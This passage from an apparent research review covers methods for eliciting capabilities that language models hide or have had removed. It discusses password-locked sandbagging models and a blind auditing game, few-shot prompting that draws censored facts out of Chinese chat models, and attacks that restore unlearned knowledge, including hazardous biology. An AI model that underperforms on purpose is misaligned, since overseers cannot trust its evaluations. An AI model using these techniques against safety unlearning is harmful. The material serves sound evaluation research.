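Finke and colleagues also built a model that resists these methods. It reported no hard flaws with a plain prompt, with one demonstration, or over ten rounds of questioning by another model, and at most 8% of them after any of three short fine-tuning runs. It still reported more than 90% of the easy flaws. In its private reasoning, it identified the hard flaws about as often as the original model did, so it still had the ability, but the demonstration test did not reveal it.

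### A blind test

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), however, one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a second team had to find the locked ones without being told how many there were.

The second team tried prompts with worked examples and 16 other system prompts. One locked model, Cedar, improved less from prompting than some models that were not locked. The team trusted these comparisons and was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. It classified only one of the five models correctly.

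After the team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct demonstration, its scores rose above their level with the password, which changed the team's view of the model. The same method would have exposed the other locked model, Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it. Cedar's gains are somewhat inflated, because the team trained on the one example many times and kept the version that scored best.

The method also produced false positives. An ordinary model gained 10 points on a hard science exam, and the team continued to suspect that it had hidden capabilities. Oak's gain of about 35 points on a set of security challenges was misleading for a different reason. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain can't have come from unlocking the model.

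Recovery spread from one task to another in Cedar, whose ability was hidden on many tasks, but hardly at all in Oak, whose ability was hidden only on the security challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery spreads, so their result may depend on how broad the lock is. A tester who fine-tunes on safe subjects could therefore miss an ability hidden only on a dangerous one.

### Why prompts and weight updates differ

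A demonstration in the prompt does not remove the lock, so it can help only if it cues the model to give good answers.

Whether demonstrations unlock a password-locked model depends on how the lock was trained. In Arora and colleagues' law, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the hidden task by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the demonstration's likelihood under the hidden task and *Q* is its likelihood under the rival task. When the MMLU lock was trained, correct demonstrations came before good and bad answers equally often, so the ratio is about 1 and an ideal Bayesian would learn almost nothing from them.

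Cedar's history fits this account. Taylor and colleagues report that early versions, trained only on default prompts, improved greatly with few-shot prompting. They then added prompts with two and five worked examples, along with other variations, to the lock's training, and the final model resisted prompting.

Fine-tuning uses the same demonstration as a target. If *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the step size, each update is

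*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇ ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

where ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of the correct answer *y* fastest. Training can repeat the example until the model is almost certain to give that answer. A prompt applies no such pressure.

Fine-tuning can make an answer more likely by getting the model to memorize it or by weakening the lock. The model already has the skill, so weakening the lock may need only a small change, and that change affects every question behind the same lock. This would explain why training on one long program can unlock programming in general, while training on a single-letter answer, which is easy to memorize, has much less effect.

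The content of the training data may hardly matter. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of their four main tasks. Training on ordinary chat partly unlocked the model that hid security flaws, much as training on web text restored biology knowledge that had been unlearned.

Le and colleagues identified a direction in their models' internal activity that separated prompts with the password from prompts without it, then moved the activity along that direction in small steps. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy stayed low until they had gone about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. They did not test demonstrations in the prompt, but a threshold like this could explain many cases where adding examples does not raise scores, because a few examples might move the activity only part of the way. The direction was also largely independent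 of subject, since one found with school science questions could unlock hazardous biology.

### How often the test misses

For ten of these models, the researchers knew what the hidden ability was and reported a separate score for a prompt with demonstrations. These are the eight models in the two tables and the two that concealed security flaws. Demonstrations clearly restored the ability in three of the ten, Qwen and the two Mistral models with ordinary locks. In the other seven (70%), demonstrations recovered less than half of it.

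That figure is a rough guide at best, because it rests on a few families of models and researchers had designed some of the locks to be hard to open. No prompt contained more than five demonstrations, although Claude 2.0 had needed far more before it complied with harmful requests. Longer prompts might have revealed some of the abilities these tests missed.

Greenblatt and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all of these experiments, which is that artificial locks may not resemble ordinary suppression. A password lock can be a simple rule attached to one phrase, while real suppression may depend on context in more complicated ways. Their training also made the strong answers unusually prominent in the model, which could make them easier to recover. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock already in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data as for models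 locked afterwards.

Le and colleagues' results strengthen the objection. They found that suppression by a prompt, by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning each had its own direction inside the model. An edit based on prompted suppression recovered almost none of the ability that fine-tuning had locked. A method that recovers abilities suppressed in one way may therefore fail when they are suppressed in another.

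These differences could make the miss rate for ordinary suppression higher or lower. A model that reasons about when to hide an ability might resist demonstrations better than one with a fixed password rule. But a developer who trains a model to avoid a subject has little reason to make it fail after correct answers to unrelated questions, so ordinary suppression may be easier to lift than Cedar's lock. Censored chat models are a more natural test, because their developers suppressed real knowledge for reasons unrelated to these experiments.

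## Censored Chinese models and unrelated examples

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of chat models they trained to censor politics and history. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or present the government's account as fact. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared several ways to get truthful answers from such models. One of the most effective was to put 16 general-knowledge questions, each with a truthful answer, before the sensitive question.

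### Why censored models make a natural test

Secrets that researchers plant in models, such as password locks, may not resemble ordinary suppression. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, for instance, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to hint at a word without ever saying it. Chinese developers censored their models for their own reasons, so results on these models are more likely to carry over to other products whose makers have suppressed a subject.

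The drawback is that nobody has a list of what a censored model knows. Casademunt and colleagues infer this knowledge from the models' inconsistent answers. When asked the same question repeatedly, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often gives a false answer but sometimes gives a true and detailed one. A model that had never learned the facts could give such an answer only by luck.

The models can also recognize many of their own false answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, flagged 90% and 6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt also asked about bias and evasion, and a model might flag an answer for sounding like an official statement even if it had not learned what happened.

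Censorship varies between developers. A post summarizing *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* lists Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax as censored families, but reports that GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high on the same questions without special prompting.

### Questions, facts and scores

To build the test, Casademunt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet, Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Great Leap Forward and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

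They also needed a list of true facts for each question. GPT-4.1 mini answered every question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 broke the answers into single claims. The researchers merged near-duplicates, dropped any claim that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. One question asks what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008. The facts listed for it include that he was one of the main drafters of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto.

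Each censored model then answered every test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and the paper calls this grade the honesty score. Gemini also judged whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact on the list.

The researchers' single-response measures describe an average answer, which is what an ordinary user would see. Their ten-response measures pool all ten answers to a question and count a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Pooling suits a tester who wants to know what is in the weights and can ask as often as necessary. It is also lenient, because a model that has a 10% chance of stating a fact each time, and never contradicts it, has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of stating it at least once in ten answers.

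### Sixteen unrelated examples

The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models answer truthfully. A typical question is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Each censored model first answered the questions itself. Gemini 3 Flash then removed the answers that were wrong or untruthful, which left 533 for Qwen3-32B and 479 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that also handles images. For every test response, the researchers drew 16 of the remaining question-answer pairs at random and placed them in the prompt as earlier turns of the conversation.

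The prompt contained only answers that the censored model had already given about other subjects. Examples written by a Western model might have carried over some of that model's knowledge or opinions, which would then have been a possible source of the missing facts.

The table shows results without examples, then with 16. The last row gives GPT-4.1 mini's scores without examples, as an upper limit.

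| Model | Honesty score | Facts in one response | Facts over ten responses | Responses contradicting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 → 66.1 | 44.9% → 72.3% | 68.8% → 85.9% | 36.6% → 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 → 25.8 | 14.1% → 33.7% | 26.5% → 49.7% | 45.4% → 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 14.8% → 74.4% | 26.1% → 92.0% | 37.6% → 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 24.5% → 61.8% | 41.3% → 87.4% | 43.9% → 17.7% |
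| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 25.4% → 45.2% | 39.5% → 67.2% | 43.8% → 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 82.0% | 97.8% | 3.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. Its average response stated about one in seven of the facts without examples and about three in four with them. When asked about restrictions on Islamic practice in Xinjiang without examples, R1 gave three published answers that all say China protects religious freedom, and they score between 0 and 10. With examples, one answer still says this, but the other two describe demolished mosques and score 100. The average seems to have risen partly because R1 gave the official answer less often, rather than because every answer became a little more candid.

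Qwen3.5-397B gained much less. Its honesty score reached 50.5, and nearly a third of its responses still contradicted at least one fact. But the examples did not bring out all of the model's knowledge. When the researchers removed the chat format and had it continue a passage of ordinary text, it recovered 80.5% of the facts over ten responses, compared with 67.2% with the examples. DeepSeek-R1 recovered more with the examples (92.0%) than with plain text (86.7%).

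Asking for the truth improved recovery less. Telling Qwen3-32B to be honest raised its ten-response recovery from 68.8% to 76.1%. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to be neutral and accurate left its recovery almost unchanged at 26.9% and doubled its refusal rate to 35.4%.

### Comparison with honesty fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller models to be honest in general. In the training conversations, an assistant gives an answer that may or may not be deceptive, the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant replies truthfully. The researchers trained only on that last reply. The conversations covered matters unrelated to the censored topics, such as language exams.

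On Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuning raised the honesty score from 17.2 to 40.2, while examples in the prompt raised it only to 25.8. Over ten responses, the fine-tuned model recovered 73.2% of the facts. The examples achieved about half of the improvement that fine-tuning did (23 percentage points out of 47), so a tester who had tried only examples would have missed much of what the model knew.

On Qwen3-32B, prompting with the examples revealed 85.9% of the facts over ten responses, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's advantage on the smaller model therefore doesn't show that changing the weights always reveals more. Each method gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, so a tester should use the higher of the two results.

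The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat exchanges not designed to teach honesty. This made the models more truthful too, but the improvement disappeared when they kept the Alpaca questions and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers. That result counts against the idea that almost any further training weakens censorship. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have moved the models toward non-Chinese values. If so, fine-tuning on harmless text can change a model's opinions as well as uncover its knowledge, even when the text contains none of the facts being tested. This is less of a concern for the few-shot examples because each model wrote its own.

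### Where the recovered facts came from

The examples contain nothing about the censored topics, so the model can't have learned from them that Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08 or where the founder of Falun Gong settled. If the model states such facts, it must be recalling them from its weights.

This argument matters more for DeepSeek-R1 than for Qwen3-32B. Without examples, Qwen3-32B recovered 68.8% of the facts over ten responses, so its occasional true answers already show that it knows most of them. The examples mainly made those answers more frequent. DeepSeek-R1 recovered only 26.1%. It stated 14.8% of the facts in an average response, so ten responses would have brought out about 80% if every fact had had the same independent chance of coming up. Instead, nearly half of the facts never came up, either correctly or incorrectly, and the model contradicted another quarter more often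 than it stated them. Repeating the question was evidently not enough to get past R1's censorship, and for about two thirds of the facts, the evidence that R1 knows them comes from the responses with examples.

#### Guessing

Questions with written answers have no chance level, so a lucky guess is harder to rule out than on a four-option test. Some of the questions also make their answers easy to guess. One is about how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives and associates after he won the Nobel Prize, and a model that knew nothing about him could guess that they suffered surveillance and harassment. One published answer to this question, produced by a method other than few-shot prompting, gets his wife's name wrong. Gemini 3 Flash still credited it with nine facts and no contradictions, although the answer's honesty score of 20 out of 100 did reflect the error.

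The few-shot answers to the same question are harder to explain as guesses, because they mention Charter 08 and an 11-year prison sentence, and the question refers to neither. Guessing also probably doesn't explain the rise from 26.1% to 92.0%, especially since the share of facts that R1 mostly contradicted fell from 24.8% to 3.6%. A model that had only become more talkative would probably have made more mistakes as well.

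Qwen3-VL-8B is a less certain case. Its responses included more facts when the prompt had examples, but they contradicted the facts about as often as before. Most of the improvement over ten responses came from facts that the responses without examples had not addressed, so part of it could be due to longer answers that included some plausible guesses.

Casademunt and colleagues had an uncensored model to show the highest score one could expect. They did not have a control model that lacked the facts, which would have shown how much credit guessing can earn, and so the lowest score to expect.

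#### The choice of questions

The scores with and without examples both came from new responses, so selecting the questions with the worst answers can't explain the improvement. Some of those questions will have scored badly by chance in the first five responses and would do better on a second try whatever the prompt, but this would raise both scores. The selection also involved only Qwen3-32B, and three of the other four models improved by at least as much on the honesty score.

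The selection limits what the results cover. A refusal earned 50 points and a false answer close to 0, so the lowest-scoring questions were mostly those that drew false answers. The researchers wanted this because they were studying honesty rather than jailbreaks. Without examples, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time in the test, so the experiment gives little information about questions that a model always refuses.

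It is also weak evidence about obscure knowledge. GPT-5.2 was instructed to write about the best-known aspects of each topic, and the list included only facts that appeared in at least three of GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Widely reported facts like these are the ones a large model is most likely to have learned. A model might recover nearly all of them and still lack or conceal the details that specialists know.

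#### Automated grading

Language models did almost all of the judging. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reference facts, picked the truthful examples and graded the answers, so if it was wrong about a fact, the error could have affected all three steps. Its two measures also do not always agree. It credited each of three few-shot answers about Liu Xiaobo's relatives with 15 facts and no contradictions, but gave them honesty scores of 35, 55 and 60.

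Other papers test much the same topics but score models differently. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests ways of detecting deception, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and discards refusals. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) needs no judge for its 31 facts, because it compares the probability a model gives to a true statement with the probabilities of several false ones. An 8-billion-parameter model strongly preferred the true statement that the Chinese government used military force against protesters in 1989. It had a similarly strong preference for a false statement about whether China censors discussion of the massacre. Comparing probabilities avoids grading errors, but a low probability for the truth could mean either suppression or ignorance, so testers would still have to check whether unrelated examples raised it.

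Grading errors could produce a change as large as R1's only if they differed greatly between the two conditions. They matter more for small differences, such as the one between two methods on the same model.

### Random chat also helped

The researchers had expected truthful examples to work by setting a pattern of truthfulness. To check, they replaced them with random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness, and honesty scores still rose notably. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from filling the context with earlier conversation. Kim and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant filler could replace harmful examples in jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that censorship training may work mainly when a sensitive question opens the conversation, and weaken after several turns.

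The law that Arora and colleagues derived also suggests that the examples help at least partly through something other than evidence about the task. A censored assistant and an uncensored one would give much the same answer about watermelon seeds, and these answers came from the censored model, so they should barely change the odds between censored and uncensored behaviour. Keeping only the truthful answers may add a little evidence for truthfulness, but random chat adds none and still helped.

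Another experiment in the study fits the idea that the examples disable some general defence. The researchers tested versions of both Qwen3 models in which other developers had removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. In Qwen3-32B, this recovered 85.7% of the facts over ten responses, almost exactly as many as the examples did, even though the original model had seldom refused. The model's false answers may therefore depend on some of the same mechanisms as refusals. In the smaller model, by contrast, refusals nearly vanished, but the share of responses that contradicted a fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

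Random chat can't have taught the model the facts either, so the random-chat result doesn't weaken the case for recall. A higher score after 16 truthful answers is still evidence of suppressed knowledge, but it is not evidence that the truthfulness of the examples brought the knowledge out. The result also means that a model tested with a single question at the start of a conversation can look more censored than its users will find it after a few exchanges.

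The content of the context may matter too. In random chat, an assistant typically answers what the user asks, and the model could follow that pattern. Testing the effect of length alone would require neutral text with no answers in it, or conversations in which the assistant is evasive. The researchers attribute most, but not all, of the benefit to the filled context.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also suggests that the content of the examples matters somewhat. According to the summary post, R1's written reasoning very often refers to the earlier factual questions before it considers what to tell the user. In one case, R1 inferred from the range of previous questions that the user was inquisitive and had no strong ideological biases. Written reasoning doesn't always show what caused an answer, however. The larger models also received only the truthful examples, so nobody knows whether random chat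 would have worked as well on R1. If R1 does use the examples to judge the user, that affects its decision to answer and not the source of the facts.

### A peak at 16 examples

On Qwen3-32B, the honesty score rose up to 16 examples and began to fall at 32. The researchers had expected more examples to produce more truthful answers, based on Anil and colleagues' work on many-shot jailbreaking.

The evidence for the exact position of the peak is weak because the comparison used only one model and the ten tuning questions. If the score on a single question dropped from 90 to 10, the average would fall by eight points. The researchers drew new examples for every response, which reduces the effect of any one unlucky selection but doesn't make up for having so few questions.

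If the fall is real, the random-chat result suggests a possible explanation. The examples may help because they move the sensitive question away from the start of the conversation. Most of that benefit would come from the first several exchanges, while a longer prompt might make the model worse at answering in general, so the score would eventually decline. If accuracy on uncensored questions also fell from 32 examples onward, the decline would have nothing to do with censorship.

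Whatever the cause, the model has the same weights with 32 examples as with 16, so the lower score can't mean that it knows less. A negative result at 64 or 256 examples would be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge unless the tester had also tried fewer examples.

A curve that peaks and then falls has no plateau, so the plateau in Arora and colleagues' law also can't be used to estimate how much a model knows. The peak shows only how much the best prompt recovered. The other four models in the study received 16 examples because that number had worked well for Qwen3-32B. Some of the shortfall on Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-8B may come from using the wrong number of examples.

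## Supplying facts about the forgotten subject

The 16 examples that restored facts in censored Chinese models contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the weights. Many tests of unlearned models instead put information about the forgotten subject in the prompt. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this in-context relearning and mentions that the added text is typically a book summary or background information. Such text may cue recall better than unrelated examples do, but the model can also copy or reason from it. Correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of knowledge in the weights when the text gives more away.

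### How a model forgot Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter novels. They found that reversing ordinary training, by penalizing the model for correctly predicting the text, worked badly. The original model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron or Hermione, and a penalty on "Ron" mostly makes "Hermione" more likely. Where Harry introduces himself, a penalty on his name may also damage the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is".

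They wanted the model to continue each passage as if it had never been trained on the books, and combined two ways of estimating what such a model would predict. For the first, OpenAI's GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books and suggested ordinary substitutes, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then ran the original model on the altered text and used its predictions as rough targets for the real text.

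For the second, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. If a token's score was higher in this copy, the token was probably tied to the story, so they lowered its score in the targets:

*v*(target) = *v*(altered text) − *α* max(0, *v*(extra-trained copy) − *v*(altered text))

Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, and *α* was 5. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict the highest-scoring token at each point in the real books. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for the model's original training.

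Afterwards the model named a talking cat and a dragon as Harry Potter's best friends. Its scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. It still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, but attributed it to a different author and series. Eldan and Russinovich warned that even a slight hint might bring related material back, because the books are so widely discussed in training text.

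### The Familiarity score

Their main test gives the model the start of a passage related to the books and has GPT-4 grade the continuation. In the version that Lynch and colleagues used, a name or detail unique to the books earns one point. Something merely typical of the genre, such as a wizard, earns 0.2. Lucky guesses and unrelated text earn nothing. The Familiarity score is the average:

Familiarity = (unique details + 0.2 × typical details) / number of continuations

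For example, if 7 of 100 continuations contain a unique detail and another 10 contain a typical one, the score is (7 + 2) / 100 = 0.09. Lynch and colleagues also measured 0.09 for the unlearned model. This was 77% below the original model's score, which must therefore have been about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a fall from 0.290 to 0.007, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Eldan and Russinovich considered GPT-4 an inaccurate grader and checked their final model's continuations by hand.

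GPT-4 gives credit only for references that are not already in the prompt. If the prompt mentions Ron and Hermione, the model being tested gets no credit for repeating their names, because it could have copied them, but it gets a full point for adding that they went to the Gryffindor common room. Mentioning wizards also earns no credit if the prompt has already hinted at magic.

### Opening lines and plot summaries

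Lynch and colleagues tried to raise the score by adding text before each test passage. They used either the first few lines of the first novel or a summary of the series, which was one or three paragraphs long. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, and the team tried to keep the answers to the test passages out of them.

They compared the result with the unlearned model's own baseline of 0.09, and also gave the same text to the original model and measured the gap between the two:

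gap = (original model's score − unlearned model's score) / original model's score

As in a demonstration test, the second comparison shows whether the added text would help any model. Suppose a summary doubles the unlearned model's score from 0.09 to 0.18. If it also doubles the original model's score from 0.39 to 0.78, the gap is still 77%, and the summary has helped the unlearned model proportionally no more than the original. If the original's score rises only to 0.45, the gap shrinks to 60%. In the actual experiment, the added text raised the unlearned model's score above 0.09 and narrowed the gap to below 77%, but the model still scored lower than the original.

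A narrower gap doesn't prove recall, because a model that had truly forgotten the books would also have more to learn from a summary than the original model. The case for recall therefore depends on the rule against counting anything in the prompt. Even the short summary names Harry, Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, and the long one adds Dumbledore and the word "Muggles". Neither mentions Gryffindor or Snape, so a model that brings them up is drawing on its weights. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-4 saw the added summary when it graded a continuation. If GPT-4 saw only the test passage, a model could have earned full points by copying "Dumbledore" from the summary.

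A test with no summary gives better evidence that the knowledge survived. GPT-4 wrote 1,239 trivia questions about the series. The unlearned model did only a little worse than the original on questions with two options, and slightly better on short-answer questions. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the Familiarity score overstates how well this kind of unlearning works, because the unlearning trains the model to avoid the books' vocabulary when it continues a story. The model doesn't need that vocabulary to answer "A" or "B". The trivia questions may also have served as hints, since they were openly about Harry Potter.

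*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests that add information make it hard to separate what a model already knew from what the test introduced. It proposes that testers add as little information as possible, whether through the prompt or by changing the weights.

### Emphasizing words in the question

One method comes close to adding none. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers repeated a few words from the question and told the model to concentrate on them. To choose the words, they measured how much each one contributed to the original model's correct answer:

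contribution = ln *p*(answer | question) − ln *p*(answer | question without the word)

They averaged this over the answer's tokens. A large positive value means the answer is much less likely without the word.

Unlearning seemed to weaken the influence of these key words. On questions about recent news, the unlearned models relied on much the same words as the original model in 69.6% of their correct answers, but in only 35.4% of their wrong ones. The researchers reasoned that emphasizing the original key words might restore the right answers.

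Averaged over six unlearning methods, emphasis recovered 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% of those on the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge exam. For comparison, drawing several random answers from the model recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%, respectively.

The emphasized words were already in the question, so they gave the model no new information about the subject. But the researchers tried several combinations of key words for each question, and repeated attempts can produce a right answer by luck. On a four-option exam, three independent guesses include the right answer 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), more than the 54.4% recovered on WMDP. The comparison with random answers corrects for this only if both methods had the same number of attempts. The news results are more convincing because many of the questions ask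 for a name or a figure that is hard to guess.

The researchers also had to know the right answers to choose the words, since they worked back from the original model's correct responses. An outsider without the original model couldn't do that. A stricter test would fix the words in advance and allow one attempt per question.

### Hints that narrow the answer

A hint can give away the answer without stating it. If a model is asked which planet in the solar system an invented space probe called Larkspur visited, it can only guess, with a one in eight chance of being right. If the prompt adds that the planet has rings, only Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune remain, and the chance rises to one in four. If it adds that the rings are easy to see through a small telescope, the answer has to be Saturn. The model can now answer correctly every time from ordinary astronomy, without recalling anything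 about Larkspur.

If a hint leaves *m* equally likely answers out of *N*, the chance level rises from 1/*N* to 1/*m*. A tester who still uses 1/*N* will mistake some reasoning from the hint for recall.

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave hints of this sort to a small Qwen model that handles pictures and text. They selected ten public figures it could recognize in photographs and applied 13 unlearning methods to make it forget three of them: the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne. They then showed the model photographs and asked for the person's name, with and without a one-sentence description. Ferguson's description mentioned a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams.

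The table shows how often some of the models gave the right name, first without the description and then with it.

| Unlearning method | Three forgotten people | Seven retained people |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77% → 90% | 81% → 95% |
| RMU | 46% → 79% | 41% → 80% |
| SLUG | 4% → 33% | 21% → 58% |
| RAZOR | 6% → 15% | 40% → 66% |
| Mmunlearner | 0% → 0% | 87% → 97% |
| HFRU | 0% → 0% | 99% → 100% |
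| NPO | 0% → 0% | 5% → 0% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the descriptions reactivated associations that unlearning had left in place. The results for retained people suggest a less specific effect. With RMU, the descriptions helped slightly more with retained people (39 points) than with forgotten ones (33 points). Without descriptions, the RMU model named forgotten people a little more often than retained ones. RMU seems to have made the model worse at naming anybody, and the descriptions largely reversed that.

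For SLUG, which changes a single layer of the model, the hint may even have supplied the name. The researchers used one description for all 100 test photographs of each forgotten person. If one of the three descriptions always produced the person's name and the other two never did, accuracy would be 33%, which is SLUG's score. The published results don't separate the three people, so this is only a possibility. One could check it by pairing each description with a blank image or a photograph of someone else. If the model still answered "Alex Ferguson", the name would be coming from the description and not from his face.

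Some of the zeros are also stronger evidence of forgetting than others. NPO's is uninformative because the model could hardly name anyone. HFRU, which changes the part of the model that processes images, left the retained people almost perfectly recognizable, so its failure on the other three is better evidence of selective forgetting. That failure doesn't prove the model lost the faces for good, since after retraining on 1% of the forgotten people's photographs, the HFRU model named them 16% of the time and the SLUG model 87% of the time. But the retraining paired faces with names, so it may have taught the models some of the correct answers.

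### Teaching a removed concept again

A prompt can explain the forgotten subject outright rather than only hint at it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning therefore cannot guarantee that a model is unable to do something. They use "ununlearning" to mean supplying knowledge through the prompt, whether a developer removed it or the model never had it.

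They begin their argument by distinguishing basic facts from concepts built from them. In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

1. A developer decides that the model must not reason about tigers and removes the concept completely.
2. The model keeps the ideas of a cat, of size and of stripes, because it needs them for permitted subjects such as zebras.
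3. A user describes a big, striped cat in the prompt and gives it a name, which need not be "tiger".
4. The model combines the description with what it still knows and can answer questions about tigers again.

With *x* as a question about tigers and *c* as the user's description, the claim is that

*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) in the unlearned model ≈ *p*(*y* | *x*) in the original model

Better unlearning would not help, because at best it produces a model that was never trained on the concept, and such a model can still learn it from the prompt. The developer could also remove knowledge of stripes and size, but then the model would perform worse on questions about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter the model's inputs and outputs during use, though they expect these filters to be imperfect too.

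The argument is sound for concepts that follow from simpler ones, but its usefulness in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but explaining a specialized laboratory skill might take hundreds of facts, some of which the user doesn't know or wouldn't think to mention. The model must also be able to combine these facts, and the paper includes no experiment that measures how well models do this.

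A model cannot infer an isolated fact, such as the name of a particular tiger in a zoo, from general knowledge about cats. A user who wants the model to state that name must first put it in the prompt, and gains little from getting it back. Ununlearning therefore does not undermine unlearning done for privacy, which Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave out of their argument. If a model no longer holds someone's address, the deletion has worked, even though anyone who knows the address can put it in a prompt.

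It also matters who could supply the missing material. An expert could, but needs the model's help less than a novice does, and a novice may not know what to ask for. A search tool could supply it by fetching documents the user has never read. Shumailov and colleagues also ask who would be responsible if a user supplied one harmless fact and the model inferred something dangerous from it. They leave the question open but see it as another reason not to rely on unlearning alone.

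If the prompt in a demonstration test defines a tiger and the model then answers questions about tigers, the unlearning may still have worked perfectly. The result shows that people can still use the model for the subject, which is important for safety, but it is not evidence of suppressed knowledge.

### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* directly tests whether a model can use hazardous knowledge that it never learned. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage.

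The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects. On hazardous biology, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text.

The team tested whether the models could use the missing knowledge when given it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be answerable from memory for an expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract also in the prompt.

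The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book version. The filtered models had hardly any stored knowledge of the subject, so their answers must have come from the abstracts. A tester who had only the open-book scores could easily have concluded that these models had stored a good deal of knowledge about hazardous biology.

This supports only part of the ununlearning argument, because the abstracts contained the answers. The models had to understand a passage but didn't have to build a new concept from its parts. The team also notes that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds limited help. The team sees an advantage in supplying knowledge this way when a model stays on a company's servers, since the company could give trusted users, such as vetted researchers, access to a database of hazardous biology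 and withhold it from everyone else.

After the team added circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, the filtered models often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Only fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts defeated every defence the team tried.

When the prompt included 16 answered questions from the same exam, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking. Models that had never been trained on the subject therefore looked more knowledgeable than models that were suppressing their knowledge of it. Shortcuts in the exam may partly explain this. The team found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone,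 but some weaker clues may have remained, and the answered examples could have helped the models use them.

### When a model cannot use what it is told

Methods other than circuit breaking can also stop a model from using supplied facts. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, some unlearned models systematically avoid the forgotten subject even when the prompt gives information about it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, measured the problem by putting the correct answer in the prompt and then asking the model for it.

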